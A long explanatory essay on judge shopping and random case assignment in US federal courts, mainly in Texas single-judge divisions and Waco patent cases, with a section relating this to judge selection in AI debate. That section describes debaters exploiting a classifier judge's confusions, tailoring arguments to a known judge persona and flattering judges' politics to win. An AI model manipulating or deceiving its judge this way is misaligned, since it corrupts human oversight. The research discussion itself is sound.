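# Judge Shopping, Random Case Assignment and the Choice of Judges for AI Debates

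## How courts assign judges and how AI debates get theirs

In the United States, a person who sues in federal court chooses the courthouse, and the court assigns the judge, in most places at random. Random assignment keeps plaintiffs from choosing their judge only where several judges share a courthouse's cases. In some courthouses one judge hears every case, so choosing the courthouse also means choosing the judge. Lawyers call it judge shopping when a plaintiff does this deliberately. Federal courts have tried for several years to curb the practice, mostly by drawing the judge from a larger group.

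A related problem comes up in AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a human, or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Somebody has to decide who judges such debates and how much the debaters learn about the judge beforehand. A plaintiff picks where to file, but an AI debater normally has no say over its judge, who is chosen by whoever runs the debate. The debater's advantage comes from knowing who the judge is and tailoring its arguments to that judge.

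### Districts, divisions and the draw

The United States has 94 federal trial courts, one for each judicial district. Arizona is a single district, while New York and Texas have four each. Congress has split nearly all the districts further, either into formal divisions or by naming several towns where the court must sit, so that litigants and jurors don't have to travel too far. Texas has 27 divisions. In *The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions*, a March 2023 essay in One First, the law professor Steve Vladeck points out that Congress divided only the territory and left the judges of each district to divide the cases.

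Under 28 U.S.C. § 137, *Division of business among district judges*, a court with more than one judge divides its work "as provided by the rules and orders of the court". The chief judge makes sure colleagues follow those rules. If the judges cannot agree on any, the circuit's judicial council, which supervises the region's courts, makes the necessary orders. In the text on FindLaw, the statute requires random assignment only for disputes over the licence fees of certain music-rights societies, under a clause Congress added in 2018.

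So random assignment is a custom that courts follow unevenly. For *Constitutional Case Assignment*, Macfarlane (2024) read every local rule and general order on the subject in three districts and found exceptions in all of them. For instance, a prisoner's challenge to a sentence often goes back to the judge who imposed it. Most exceptions came from a chief judge's orders rather than local rules, which require a majority vote of the judges and a public comment period. Litigants have little legal basis to object, since a federal appeals court held in 2013 that a party has no due process right to random assignment.

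How far a chief judge may go alone in assigning cases is less settled. Macfarlane describes the District of Utah, whose only two judges could not agree on assignment rules in 1958, so the judicial council imposed an even, random split. In 1971 one judge went into semi-retirement, and Chief Judge Ritter issued his own rules and gave himself some of his colleague's cases. A company with a suit among them objected, and the appeals court took the case away from Ritter, ruling that the judges had to divide the work together.

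In the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Random Assignment of Federal Judges Is Important to Retain Public Confidence* (2025), Judge Curtis Collier describes how a court assigns judges by lottery. Before software took over, the clerk kept a shuffled deck of index cards with a judge's name on each, and turned over the top card whenever a new case came in. Each name was on several cards, and the same judge could come up several times in a row.

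Random assignment can give some judges a larger share of cases than others, and the odds can vary by type of case. The Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026) divides civil cases in Dallas among ten judges. Five get 12% each, the chief judge gets 5%, and four senior judges (semi-retired judges who carry a reduced load) get between 6% and 11% each. The senior judges take no patent cases or proposed class actions, so a patent suit in Dallas has six possible judges. The draw is still random, but a plaintiff who reads the order can work out the odds.

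### How a division comes down to one judge

The Northern District of Texas states in an appendix to its local rules that every civil case goes to a judge "by random draw". This is true in Dallas, but in Amarillo, in the same district, the chief judge ordered the clerk in September 2022 to give every new case to Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk. Another order that day gave every new case in Wichita Falls to Judge Reed O'Connor. The Amarillo order changed little because, as Macfarlane notes, Kacsmaryk had already been getting 95% of the civil cases there and all the criminal ones since July 2019.

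A single-judge division can arise without anyone planning it. Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo, three divisions in west Texas, are a typical example. Their long-serving judge, Sam Cummings, took senior status in 2014, and Wes Hendrix filled the seat in 2019. The two shared the work for some years. The Northern District of Texas' *Second Amended Special Order No. 3-345* (2023) gave Hendrix all the criminal cases and 67% of the civil ones, and Cummings the rest. An order of 31 December 2024 then gave Hendrix every case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* (2025), so a plaintiff who filed in Lubbock in January was certain to get him.

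The retirement left a gap, and the court chose how to fill it in its order. It could have added judges from Dallas or Fort Worth to the pool, though this would have required some driving. The Eastern District of Texas did expand the pool in one of its divisions soon afterwards. Casady (2025) reported in *EDTX Chief Judge Mazzant Carves Up Sherman Docket* that Amos Mazzant, on his first day as the district's chief judge, gave four more judges a share of the Sherman Division's cases.

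### Forum shopping and judge shopping

Plaintiffs can exploit these differences because the law often lets them sue in more than one place. They can normally sue where a defendant resides or where a substantial part of the events took place. *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), explains that a federal policy affects people in many districts, so an organisation with members across the country may be able to sue wherever an affected member lives.

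Forum shopping means filing in the court that seems most likely to rule in one's favour. Judge shopping means filing or manoeuvring so that a particular judge gets the case. CRS treats judge shopping as a type of forum shopping, which is fair as a matter of definition, but the two give a plaintiff different advantages. When California sued the first Trump administration in Oakland, it chose a court it had reason to think friendly, and the court then assigned a judge at random. A plaintiff who sued the Biden administration in Amarillo knew in advance that Judge Kacsmaryk would get the case.

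Both examples come from One First, where Vladeck openly criticizes judge shopping. He concedes that in some districts presidents of one party appointed every judge, which narrows the gap between the two practices. The gap would disappear only if all of a party's appointees ruled alike in every case, and he doubts anyone believes they would. Newer evidence also supports his distinction. Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026) includes the abstract of a study of lawsuits over immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. Daniel and Alex Klerman found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for courts, but only conservative plaintiffs shopped for judges. The study covers one field of policy, though a heavily litigated one.

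The usual objection to judge shopping concerns appearances more than bias. Even if a judge handles a hand-picked case with perfect fairness, the losing side will believe that the other side won by choosing the judge. According to the Eastern District of Tennessee's paper, the public would also suspect judges of wanting a particular outcome if they could pick their cases. Something close to that happened in Waco, Texas, where a judge who heard every new civil case set out to attract patent suits. Random assignment guards against both litigants choosing judges and judges choosing cases, provided the pool of judges is large enough. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, therefore urged districts to draw from all their judges when a suit seeks to block a state or federal policy (U.S. Courts, *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment*, 2024).

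### How an AI debate works

Irving and colleagues wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Their basic game has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two may give the same answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
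5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. The debater for Alaska replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The debater for Bali answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to survey every fact about both places, because each debater has a reason to bring up whichever fact hurts the opponent most. The scheme depends on the hope that, in their words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

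Complexity theory offers a model of how debate might help a limited judge. In this model, the judge is a fast algorithm H that can check only short, simple claims. If a single adviser supplies evidence x for an answer to question q, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", the class called NP. With two opposed debaters, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every reply y, H(q, x, y) holds", so the first debater wins only with a statement that survives every possible reply. If the debaters alternate for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

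The judge's identity plays no part in this result. H is one fixed function, and the debaters can know it completely without harm, because H reaches the right verdict on any finished debate between perfect players. The paper's one experiment tested something near this ideal. Two programs had access to an image of a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was. Each revealed three pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that received no other information. One program had to be honest and the other had to lie. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate, even though both programs could query it freely while planning their moves. The lies that succeeded clustered around this classifier's confusions, such as mistaking a 5 for an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute that to a rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels,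 which seems plausible, but it is still a small case of debaters finding where one particular judge goes wrong.

Debates with human judges need a more detailed protocol, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) developed one at New York University in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters were people, mostly from the university's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story that the judge could not see, and the software randomly assigned one to defend the right answer to a question about it and the other a wrong answer. They wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns, using short verified quotations from the story as evidence. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus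 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who stopped at 50% scored −1, and one who stopped at 90% on the right answer scored about −0.15.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to argue for. Judges reached the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, which the researchers thought might be because the model was weak at arguing and deceiving. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate once models were trained to debate.

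### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count a judge's mistakes. The use of fiction also kept the judges' opinions from interfering. In 91% of the debates at New York University, the judge started out nearly undecided, with a probability between 45% and 55%. The 84% figure is therefore weak evidence of how a judge who already holds a strong opinion would perform.

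On a question of value, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, judges rely mostly on their own convictions. Two careful people can read the same debate and name different winners, and there is no answer key to show that either is mistaken. The choice of judge therefore largely determines the outcome. The lack of an answer key also hides bad debating, because a win gained by flattering the judge's politics is recorded the same way as a win gained by better argument, and training rewards both equally.

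Irving and colleagues saw part of this. They wrote that a reader might well trust debate for telling cats from dogs in photographs but doubt it for complex moral questions, and they asked whether argument would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They also cited belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. The first remedy they listed was a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. A vote reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it helps much less if most of the judge pool leans the same way.

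Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected most debates to be judged by a model trained to predict human verdicts. The leanings of the people whose verdicts trained the model would then carry over into all of those debates.

### Picking the judge, knowing the judge, drawing again

A party may control which judge decides, know who the judge is before committing to an argument, or be able to get a redraw (a second random assignment after an unwelcome first one). Rules against one of these can still allow the others.

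The Amarillo plaintiff chose the judge and so had no use for a redraw. A plaintiff in Dallas can't choose the judge and doesn't know who it will be on the day of filing, but learns the name once the clerk has drawn it, before most of the briefs are written. If the judge seems unfavorable, the plaintiff might get a better one by dropping the suit and filing it again. The defendant in either city also learns the judge's name, but has no say in the choice.

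An AI debater in the standard protocol cannot pick its judge or ask for another, but protocols can differ in how much they tell it about the judge. Michael and colleagues hid the participants' identities from one another until after each debate, but their debaters saw the judge's probabilities after every round and so could follow what the judge believed without knowing who the judge was. A protocol could also give the debaters a judge persona, a description of the judge's background and beliefs, before the debate. Michael and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models tend to reinforce the opinions they infer in the people they talk to, which is a reason to expect AI debaters to use the persona. How much a debater can tailor to the judge also depends on how sides are assigned. It can tailor only its arguments when sides are assigned at random, but in the 2018 version each debater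 chooses its own answer and can tailor that too.

Whoever runs the debate can have all three kinds of control. A company that tests its own model recruits the human judges or selects the judging model, can measure their leanings, and can run the same debate again before a different panel. Unlike a court clerk who assigns cases with a deck of cards, the company may have a large stake in who wins. That puts it closer to Chief Judge Ritter in Utah, who wrote the assignment rules and then gave himself some of the cases.

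## Policy lawsuits filed in single-judge divisions in Texas

The best-known case of judge shopping is a challenge to mifepristone, an abortion drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2000. The lead plaintiff, the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, was a national anti-abortion group based in Tennessee. Soon after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, the group incorporated in Amarillo, Texas, and sued the FDA there. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that has asked the federal courts to end judge shopping, describes these steps in *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025).

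### The mifepristone suit, from Amarillo to the Supreme Court

A person suing the federal government may file in the district where they live, and an organisation may file where it has its principal place of business. Until Congress dropped the requirement in 1988, a plaintiff also needed a connection to a particular division within the district. Many districts have not adopted a similar rule of their own. A plaintiff who could sue in the Northern District of Texas could therefore choose among its courthouses, and in Amarillo every new case went to Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, an avowed opponent of abortion who had spent his earlier career advocating for conservative Christian causes.

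In March 2023 Kacsmaryk scheduled a hearing for a Wednesday and told the parties not to publicize it until late on Tuesday. The Washington Post found out and reported it. Vladeck comments that there would have been much less alarm if a randomly assigned judge had done the same.

Kacsmaryk suspended the drug's approval nationwide that April. The Supreme Court paused his order while the government appealed, so the drug stayed on sale. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then upheld part of the order and rejected the rest. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the original plaintiffs' case because they lacked standing, meaning the approval had not injured them in a way that entitled them to sue.

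The ruling did not decide whether the FDA had acted lawfully. In January 2025 Kacsmaryk let Idaho, Kansas and Missouri continue the suit in Amarillo, although the facts had no particular connection to his court. He transferred the case to a federal court in Missouri that September.

### Why a nationwide injunction makes one judge so valuable

Kacsmaryk's order applied to patients and doctors in every state. A nationwide injunction similarly stops the government from applying a policy to anyone in the country, not only to those who sued. Opponents of a policy then need only one judge to agree with them, so the government has to win every suit. A loss binds only the plaintiff who lost, and other plaintiffs can try elsewhere. *Get in, Litigants* (Nair, 2025) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who called this a "nearly boundless opportunity to shop for a friendly forum".

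Suppose, for illustration, that one judge in five would block a certain policy. A single suit before a randomly assigned judge would succeed 20% of the time. If five groups sue separately and each is randomly assigned a judge independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A plaintiff who can choose one of the willing judges has close to a 100% chance with one suit. If injunctions protected only the people who asked for them, that plaintiff would still win, but everyone else would have to sue for the same protection.

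The Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in Trump v. CASA in 2025, but a judge can still end a federal rule for everyone by vacating it.

Knowing the judge also affects what plaintiffs argue. According to the Brennan Center, plaintiffs who don't know which judge they will draw have a reason to moderate their legal theories so that different kinds of judges might accept them. A plaintiff who has picked the judge can write for that judge alone. This incentive seems real, though the Center offers no measurements.

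### How sure plaintiffs could be of their judge

Texas sued the Biden administration more than 100 times, as Klibanoff (2026) reports in *How more than 100 lawsuits against Biden fueled Ken Paxton's rise*. An 1892 appeals court decision held that a state resides everywhere within its borders, so Texas can choose any of its 27 divisions when it sues the federal government.

Vladeck counted 29 of these suits in federal courts in Texas by March 2023. The state had filed none in Austin, where its attorney general works, or in Houston, Dallas, San Antonio or El Paso. It filed 19 in Victoria, Amarillo and Galveston, where a single judge in each division heard every new civil case. Nair reports a later count by Vladeck of more than fifty suits up to October 2024, almost two-thirds of them in divisions where one judge heard at least 95% of the cases. The later count probably leaves out suits Texas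 filed in other states, which would explain much of the gap between fifty and 100.

The shares vary a good deal between divisions, as the courts' assignment orders show:

| Division | Judge | Share of new civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| Amarillo | Matthew Kacsmaryk | 100% |
| Wichita Falls | Reed O'Connor | 100% |
| Galveston | Jeffrey Brown | 100% |
| Victoria | Drew Tipton | 100% until February 2023, then none |
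| Lubbock | James Wesley Hendrix | 67% in 2023, 100% from the end of 2024 |
| Lake Charles, Louisiana | James Cain | 90% |
| Dallas | Several | At most 13% for any one judge |
| Houston | Several | At most 12.75% for any one judge |

Plaintiffs who choose their judge do not always win a nationwide order. The state of Texas sued in Lubbock to challenge federal guidance that hospitals must perform abortions in some medical emergencies. Nair estimates that the state had about a two-thirds chance of drawing Hendrix, but that figure relies on an order from December 2023, more than a year after the suit. Hendrix got the case and blocked the guidance in August 2022, but only in Texas. Brown, in Galveston, likewise limited an order against a clean-water rule to Texas and Idaho.

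Fort Worth was less certain still, because O'Connor shared its cases with other judges in those years. Texas filed four of Vladeck's 29 suits there. It could not count on drawing O'Connor, but it had good odds of drawing a Republican appointee. The National Immigration Law Center, an advocacy group, wrote to the chief judges in Texas about this in September 2023. It looked at nearly three dozen of the state's suits and found that Texas had at least a 95% chance of avoiding a Democratic appointee in every one. Choosing a court for its odds is closer to forum shopping than to judge shopping, although with odds this high the difference may not matter much to the other side.

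In a comparable case outside Texas, Missouri and Louisiana sued in Monroe, Louisiana, in 2022 over federal officials' pressure on social media companies to remove posts. The case went to Judge Terry Doughty, who in July 2023 barred many officials and agencies from most such contacts with the companies. The Fifth Circuit narrowed his order, and the Supreme Court reversed in Murthy v. Missouri in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the same reason it gave in the mifepristone ruling that month.

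In 2023 the Biden administration's Justice Department asked judges in Victoria, Lubbock and Amarillo to transfer three of these suits, arguing that a state resides only in its capital. All three judges refused. At the Victoria hearing, a lawyer for Texas told Tipton that the state had filed there "because of our experience with you". Tipton still ruled, according to Vladeck, that the department could not show improper judge shopping unless it was willing to argue that he was biased.

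In the Amarillo case, a group of states challenged a rule on how retirement plans may invest. The court upheld the rule in September 2023, but the Fifth Circuit set that decision aside the next year. Choosing the judge improves a plaintiff's odds, sometimes greatly, but the judge can still rule against the plaintiff.

### The Justice Department and the FTC turn to Texas

By 2026 the Justice Department, now under President Trump, was bringing its own cases to the Northern District. In July 2025 it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to providers of gender-affirming care for young people, and courts had cancelled at least seven of them, according to KFF's *Texas Emerges as Focus of New Trump Administration Actions* (2026). One subpoena went to Rhode Island Hospital, which does not operate in Texas.

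On 28 April 2026 the department wrote to the hospital, proposing to discuss the records that week. Two days later, without warning, it asked the federal court in Fort Worth to enforce the subpoena. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that O'Connor granted the request within hours and gave the hospital 14 days to comply. His later order, *In the Matter of Administrative Subpoena 25-1431-032* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026), placed the department's nationwide investigation in the Fort Worth division, although the department had not explained in detail why it belonged there.

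In Rhode Island, by contrast, Judge Mary McElroy quashed the subpoena on 13 May and wrote that prosecutors had "misrepresented and withheld information" from both courts (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Blasts DOJ, Blocks Transgender Care Records Release*, 2026). She later referred department lawyers for possible discipline (CBS News, *Rhode Island judge refers DOJ lawyers for possible discipline*). The department reviewed her accusations and rejected them (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Hits Back at Rhode Island Judge in Transgender Records Case*, 2026).

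Federal prosecutors in Texas also sought transgender patients' records from New York hospitals, this time through a criminal investigation. Judge Katherine Polk Failla temporarily blocked the subpoenas in June. She accused the Justice Department of turning to criminal law because judges around the country kept refusing its civil requests, according to *Judge temporarily blocks subpoenas in criminal probe of transgender care* (Neumeister, 2026).

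The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, took a similar route. On 17 June 2026, it and four states sued the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), claiming that the association had misled parents (Pineda, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission sues transgender medical nonprofit over pediatric statements*). The suit, filed in Texas, went to O'Connor. A month earlier, another federal court had found that the FTC's investigation violated the First Amendment. Techdirt's *FTC Sues Transgender Health Nonprofit* (2026) criticizes this sequence as retaliation for speech.

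The FTC asked O'Connor for an emergency order that would limit WPATH's ability to seek help from other courts. He cancelled the hearing and said he would wait for Chief Judge James Boasberg in Washington to rule first in WPATH's own lawsuit (The Advocate, *Trump officials were so extreme in transgender health case*, 2026). This was an unusual setback for the government in O'Connor's courtroom. The choice of court was still drawing criticism in October, when Law360 published *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate*.

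The Trump administration has complained loudly about single judges who block its policies. Mattathias Schwartz, a New York Times reporter, told KERA News in September 2026 that officials call such judges "rogue" when they lose, then go to North Texas and ask individual judges there to use much the same power in their favour. In 2023 the Justice Department asked judges in Lubbock and Amarillo to give up cases that Texas and other states had steered to them, but three years later it was filing in the same district. According to KERA's caption for the interview, nearly all of the district's cases go to O'Connor, but the court's assignment orders contradict this.

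### What the chosen judge decides before any appeal

Choosing the trial judge can also help a plaintiff on appeal. The trial judge decides which evidence to admit and whom to believe, and an appeals court will normally overturn findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. In 2022, Texas argued before the Supreme Court that it had standing to challenge immigration enforcement priorities. The state's lawyer relied on facts that Tipton had found in Victoria, and Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that Texas had picked Tipton to hear the case.

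The judge also sets the timetable, and either speed or delay can help the plaintiff. A party that learns of a case after the judge has ruled, as Rhode Island Hospital did, has to start by trying to get the order undone. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, argues that plaintiffs choose judges for their procedures as well as their opinions. Patent owners, for example, look for judges whose handling of a case pressures the defendant to settle.

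Settlement pressure may have mattered in Amarillo as well. In autumn 2024 Donald Trump, a Florida resident, sued CBS, a New York company, in Kacsmaryk's court over an interview with his election opponent. The stated link to Amarillo was that some residents had watched the interview. The Brennan Center thought CBS's willingness to settle might partly reflect its expectations about the judge. CBS's parent company settled for $16 million in July 2025. It had other reasons to settle, including a merger that needed federal approval, so it is hard to tell how much the judge affected the outcome. Settling a case also means that an appeals court cannot correct any errors the trial judge might have made in it.

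Interim orders are probably the judge's strongest power, because they bind the parties before the dispute is resolved. Rhode Island Hospital appealed O'Connor's order on 6 May and asked him to suspend it during the appeal. He refused four days later because he thought the hospital was unlikely to win its appeal and Fort Worth was a proper venue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re: Administrative Subpoena 25-1431-032*. Judges ordinarily have to predict whether a higher court will overturn them when they rule on such requests, but this means the chosen judge also decides first whether the order should wait for an appeal.

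### Whether appeals solve the problem

The two best-known cases give some support to the view that appeals are enough to check judge shopping. The Supreme Court blocked Kacsmaryk's mifepristone order before it could take the drug off the market, and it also reversed Doughty's order. A trial judge chosen by the plaintiffs can't settle national policy permanently if the government keeps appealing and the Supreme Court agrees to hear the case.

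Those conditions are often not met, however, and even a successful appeal takes time. When the Biden administration took office in January 2021, it announced a 100-day pause on deportations. Texas sued in Victoria two days later and obtained a nationwide injunction from Tipton in February. The pause was due to expire in the spring, so reversing the injunction after that might have had little effect.

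Some harms are also irreversible, since winning an appeal does not make a medical file private again once a hospital has disclosed it. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Still Demands Trans Care Data Despite Clashing Order* (2026) reports that five days after McElroy quashed the hospital subpoena, O'Connor ordered the hospital to give the records to his court to hold while the appeals continued. The hospital prepared to comply by a midnight deadline, according to The Providence Eye's *Rhode Island Hospital Intends to Release Records*, and lawyers for Rhode Island's child advocate asked a different appeals court for emergency help. Holding the records in court gave the patients some protection.

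A plaintiff who files in Texas or Louisiana also chooses the Fifth Circuit to hear the first appeal, and the Brennan Center calls that court an ideological outlier. The Center has taken a side in this dispute, but the mifepristone case fits its description, because the Fifth Circuit upheld part of an order that the Supreme Court then rejected. A defendant can object to the venue, but the chosen judge rules on the objection, and that ruling is usually hard to appeal.

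An appeal also needs somebody who wants to bring one. On 22 June 2026 Texas sued the Justice Department in Wichita Falls, where O'Connor gets every new case. The suit attacked a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges shelve deportation cases indefinitely. The department agreed with Texas. Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours* gives the times from the court's docket:

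- At 1:51 p.m. Texas filed its complaint.
- At 2:59 p.m. the two sides jointly asked O'Connor to grant what the complaint sought.
- At 6:29 p.m. he granted much of it. He annulled the rule and barred future administrations from reissuing it without express authority from Congress.

The case took 278 minutes. Its practical effect may be modest, because the Trump administration had already cut back the practice. Monica Haymond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the outlet that administrations have settled with friendly plaintiffs since the Carter years, but that the speed and breadth of this ruling were different. She hoped the Fifth Circuit would correct it, but neither party had a reason to appeal.

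## Patent cases in Waco before and after random assignment

Patent owners chose their judge in Waco, Texas, in far more cases than states did in Amarillo or Victoria. In July 2022 the court began assigning judges to these patent cases at random. The law on who could sue there stayed the same, so researchers could estimate how many plaintiffs had filed in Waco because of the judge.

### How Waco drew a quarter of the country's patent suits

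Alan Albright had spent nearly two decades as an intellectual property lawyer when President Trump nominated him to the Western District of Texas in January 2018. He lived in Austin but set up his chambers 100 miles north in Waco, where the courthouse had no district judge. He took office that September, and the court's rules assigned him every civil case filed in Waco.

Waco has no large technology industry, but a company with a regular place of business anywhere in the Western District can face a patent suit in any of the district's seven divisions. The district includes Austin and San Antonio, so many large technology firms and retailers could be sued in Waco even if they did no business there.

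*Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) traces the growth in patent filings. In the year before Albright arrived, patent owners filed about 17 cases a quarter in the whole district, three of them in Waco. Over the next three years the district received about 140 a quarter, and nearly all went to him. Waco received more than 20% of the country's new patent cases in 2020 and 25% in 2021. Firms that specialize in enforcing patents, known as non-practicing entities, brought about 80% of the Waco cases.

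Albright had advertised for patent cases in interviews, speeches and conference appearances. The local newspaper wrote in early 2019 that he had "let it be known in no uncertain terms" that he wanted Waco to become a hub for them. Paul Gugliuzza, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls this "forum selling" in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026). A judge who wants more cases can compete for them by offering terms that plaintiffs like.

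His main offer was an early trial date. Under his standing order, the claim construction hearing, which settles what the patent's terms mean, came five months after the first case conference, and the trial came a year after that. An accused company can also ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office, to reconsider whether the patent is valid. That review takes about 18 months, and the Board often refused to begin one if the trial was due before the review would end. An early scheduled date could therefore protect a patent from review even if the trial was later postponed.

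Lawyers also believed that Albright rarely paused a case to wait for the Board, and that he was reluctant to rule that a patent covered something that can't be patented. The Supreme Court had exposed many software and finance patents to that objection in 2014, and Waco had an unusually large share of them. *West Texas Spreads Patent Case Duties, Curbing Judge Albright* (Handler, 2022) reports that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, repeatedly rebuked him for refusing to transfer cases and increasingly made him send them to California, where many of the accused companies are based. A company with a good defense might still have to spend heavily before anyone ruled on it, which was a reason to settle.

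### The orders of 2022 to 2025

In November 2021, leading members of a Senate subcommittee complained to Chief Justice John Roberts about the concentration of patent cases in Waco. Two months later, he asked a committee of the Judicial Conference to look into it. On 25 July 2022, before anyone had proposed legislation, Orlando Garcia, the Western District's chief judge, ordered that new Waco patent cases be randomly assigned among twelve of the district's judges, including Albright.

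The order covered only patent cases filed in Waco. Albright kept the cases he already had, 866 of the district's 906 open patent cases, according to Winston & Strawn's *New Policy Impacts Patent Case Assignments Filed in Waco* (2022).

Random assignment also nearly lapsed. Shortly before his term as chief judge ended that November, Garcia signed a general order that appeared to give Albright every Waco case again. His successor, Alia Moses, restored the random draw on 16 December, as Naman Howell's *WDTX* (2022) explains.

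Albright continued to get many more cases than random assignment alone would have given him. The court had begun sending each new suit to the judge who had handled earlier suits between the same parties over the same patents, and that was usually Albright. As a result, he received 48% of Waco's filings in the second quarter of 2024, according to *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco's Patent Cases* by RPX, a company that tracks patent risk.

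Moses tightened the rules for random assignment on 30 May 2024. The Western District of Texas' *Order Assigning the Business of the Court* (2024) names twelve judges to whom cases are randomly assigned. A party that wants to consolidate its case with related ones must now file a motion, with legal and factual reasons, before the judge who has the case it wants to move. That judge can still agree to the move. Judge Kathleen Cardone, who had been randomly assigned a suit against LG Electronics, soon sent it to Albright with his consent because he had presided over six earlier suits in the same dispute (RPX's *Judge Cardone Takes West Texas Case Assignment Matter into Her Own Hands* (2024)).

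By the last quarter of 2024, Albright had only 1% of the country's patent caseload, according to RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright’s Caseload in 2024* (2025). He then moved to Austin. The Western District of Texas' *Amended Order Assigning Business of the Court* (2025) gave him 40% of Austin's civil and criminal cases and left him all of Waco's except the patent suits. He left the bench in August 2026 and joined the law firm A&O Shearman, which announced the move on 1 September, according to ip fray's *Judge Alan D. Albright, known for transforming Texas’ Western District* (2026).

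### How far filings fell

Ganglmair and colleagues gathered data on patent cases from July 2017 to October 2023. Filings rise and fall for many reasons, so a simple count before and after the order could mislead. They therefore compared the change in the Western District with the change in 78 other districts over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in June 2026 as *Randomly Albright*. The December 2024 manuscript reports these results:

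- Albright's share of new patent cases filed in Waco fell from 100% to an average of 11%.
- New patent filings in the Western District fell by about 54 a month, from an average of 76 to 22, or 71%.
- Filings by non-practicing entities fell by about 72%, so these firms reacted much like everyone else.

Albright's 11% is a little above one in twelve partly because the pool shrank when one judge retired and another took senior status and stopped hearing patent cases. His share also fluctuated because the numbers were small. In December 2022, plaintiffs filed only five cases in Waco, and Albright drew two.

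The main result holds up in other analyses. The researchers built an artificial comparison court from the ten other districts most popular with patent owners, and the Western District's filings fell by about 68% relative to it. They still found a drop of 48 cases a month when they repeated the main analysis without IP Edge, a firm that had filed an unusual burst of suits just before the order. Suits that moved to other districts would exaggerate the drop by raising filings in the comparison group, but not by much. Even if all 54 suits a month had moved, the other 78 districts would have gained an average of only about 0.7 a month each.

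The treatment of related cases matters more. Ganglmair and colleagues excluded them because they had bypassed random assignment, which makes sense for measuring the appeal of a random judge. However, they separated related cases from new ones only from the date of the order onward. The earlier average of 76 therefore includes repeat suits over the same patents, which probably makes the fall look larger than it was. With related cases included, filings had partly recovered by the end of 2022, according to RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases*. The 71% is the fall in new disputes brought to the district, and its total patent workload fell by less.

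Helmers and Love received funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and Ganglmair had a grant from the German Research Foundation. Technology companies were frequent defendants in Waco, so the trade group had an interest in the findings. Its funding is more of a concern for the researchers' account of why patent owners liked Albright than for the filing counts, which anyone can check against court records.

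### Why the odds of getting one judge matter

To explain the drop, Ganglmair and colleagues modeled a patent owner deciding where to sue. The owner wins at trial with probability ω and then collects a prize W. If the owner loses, the court invalidates the patent with probability μ, which costs the owner N in lost licensing income. Legal costs are cP for the plaintiff and cD for the defendant.

Most such suits settle. In the model, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and each side has an even chance of being the one to make it. The plaintiff can demand up to ωW + cD, which is what a trial would cost the defendant on average. The defendant can offer as little as ωW − (1−ω)μN − cP, which is what the plaintiff would expect to keep after a trial. The expected settlement is the average of the two:

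S = ωW − (1−ω)μN/2 + (cD − cP)/2

Legal costs are the same everywhere, so they drop out when the plaintiff compares courts. Filing in the Western District is at least as good as filing elsewhere if

(1−ω)(N/2)ρ(μH−μL) ≥ ω(WH−WL) − k

The new symbols are:

- ρ, the probability that Albright gets the case
- μL, the lower probability of losing the patent if he does
- μH, the higher probability before any other judge
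- WL, the prize available in the Western District
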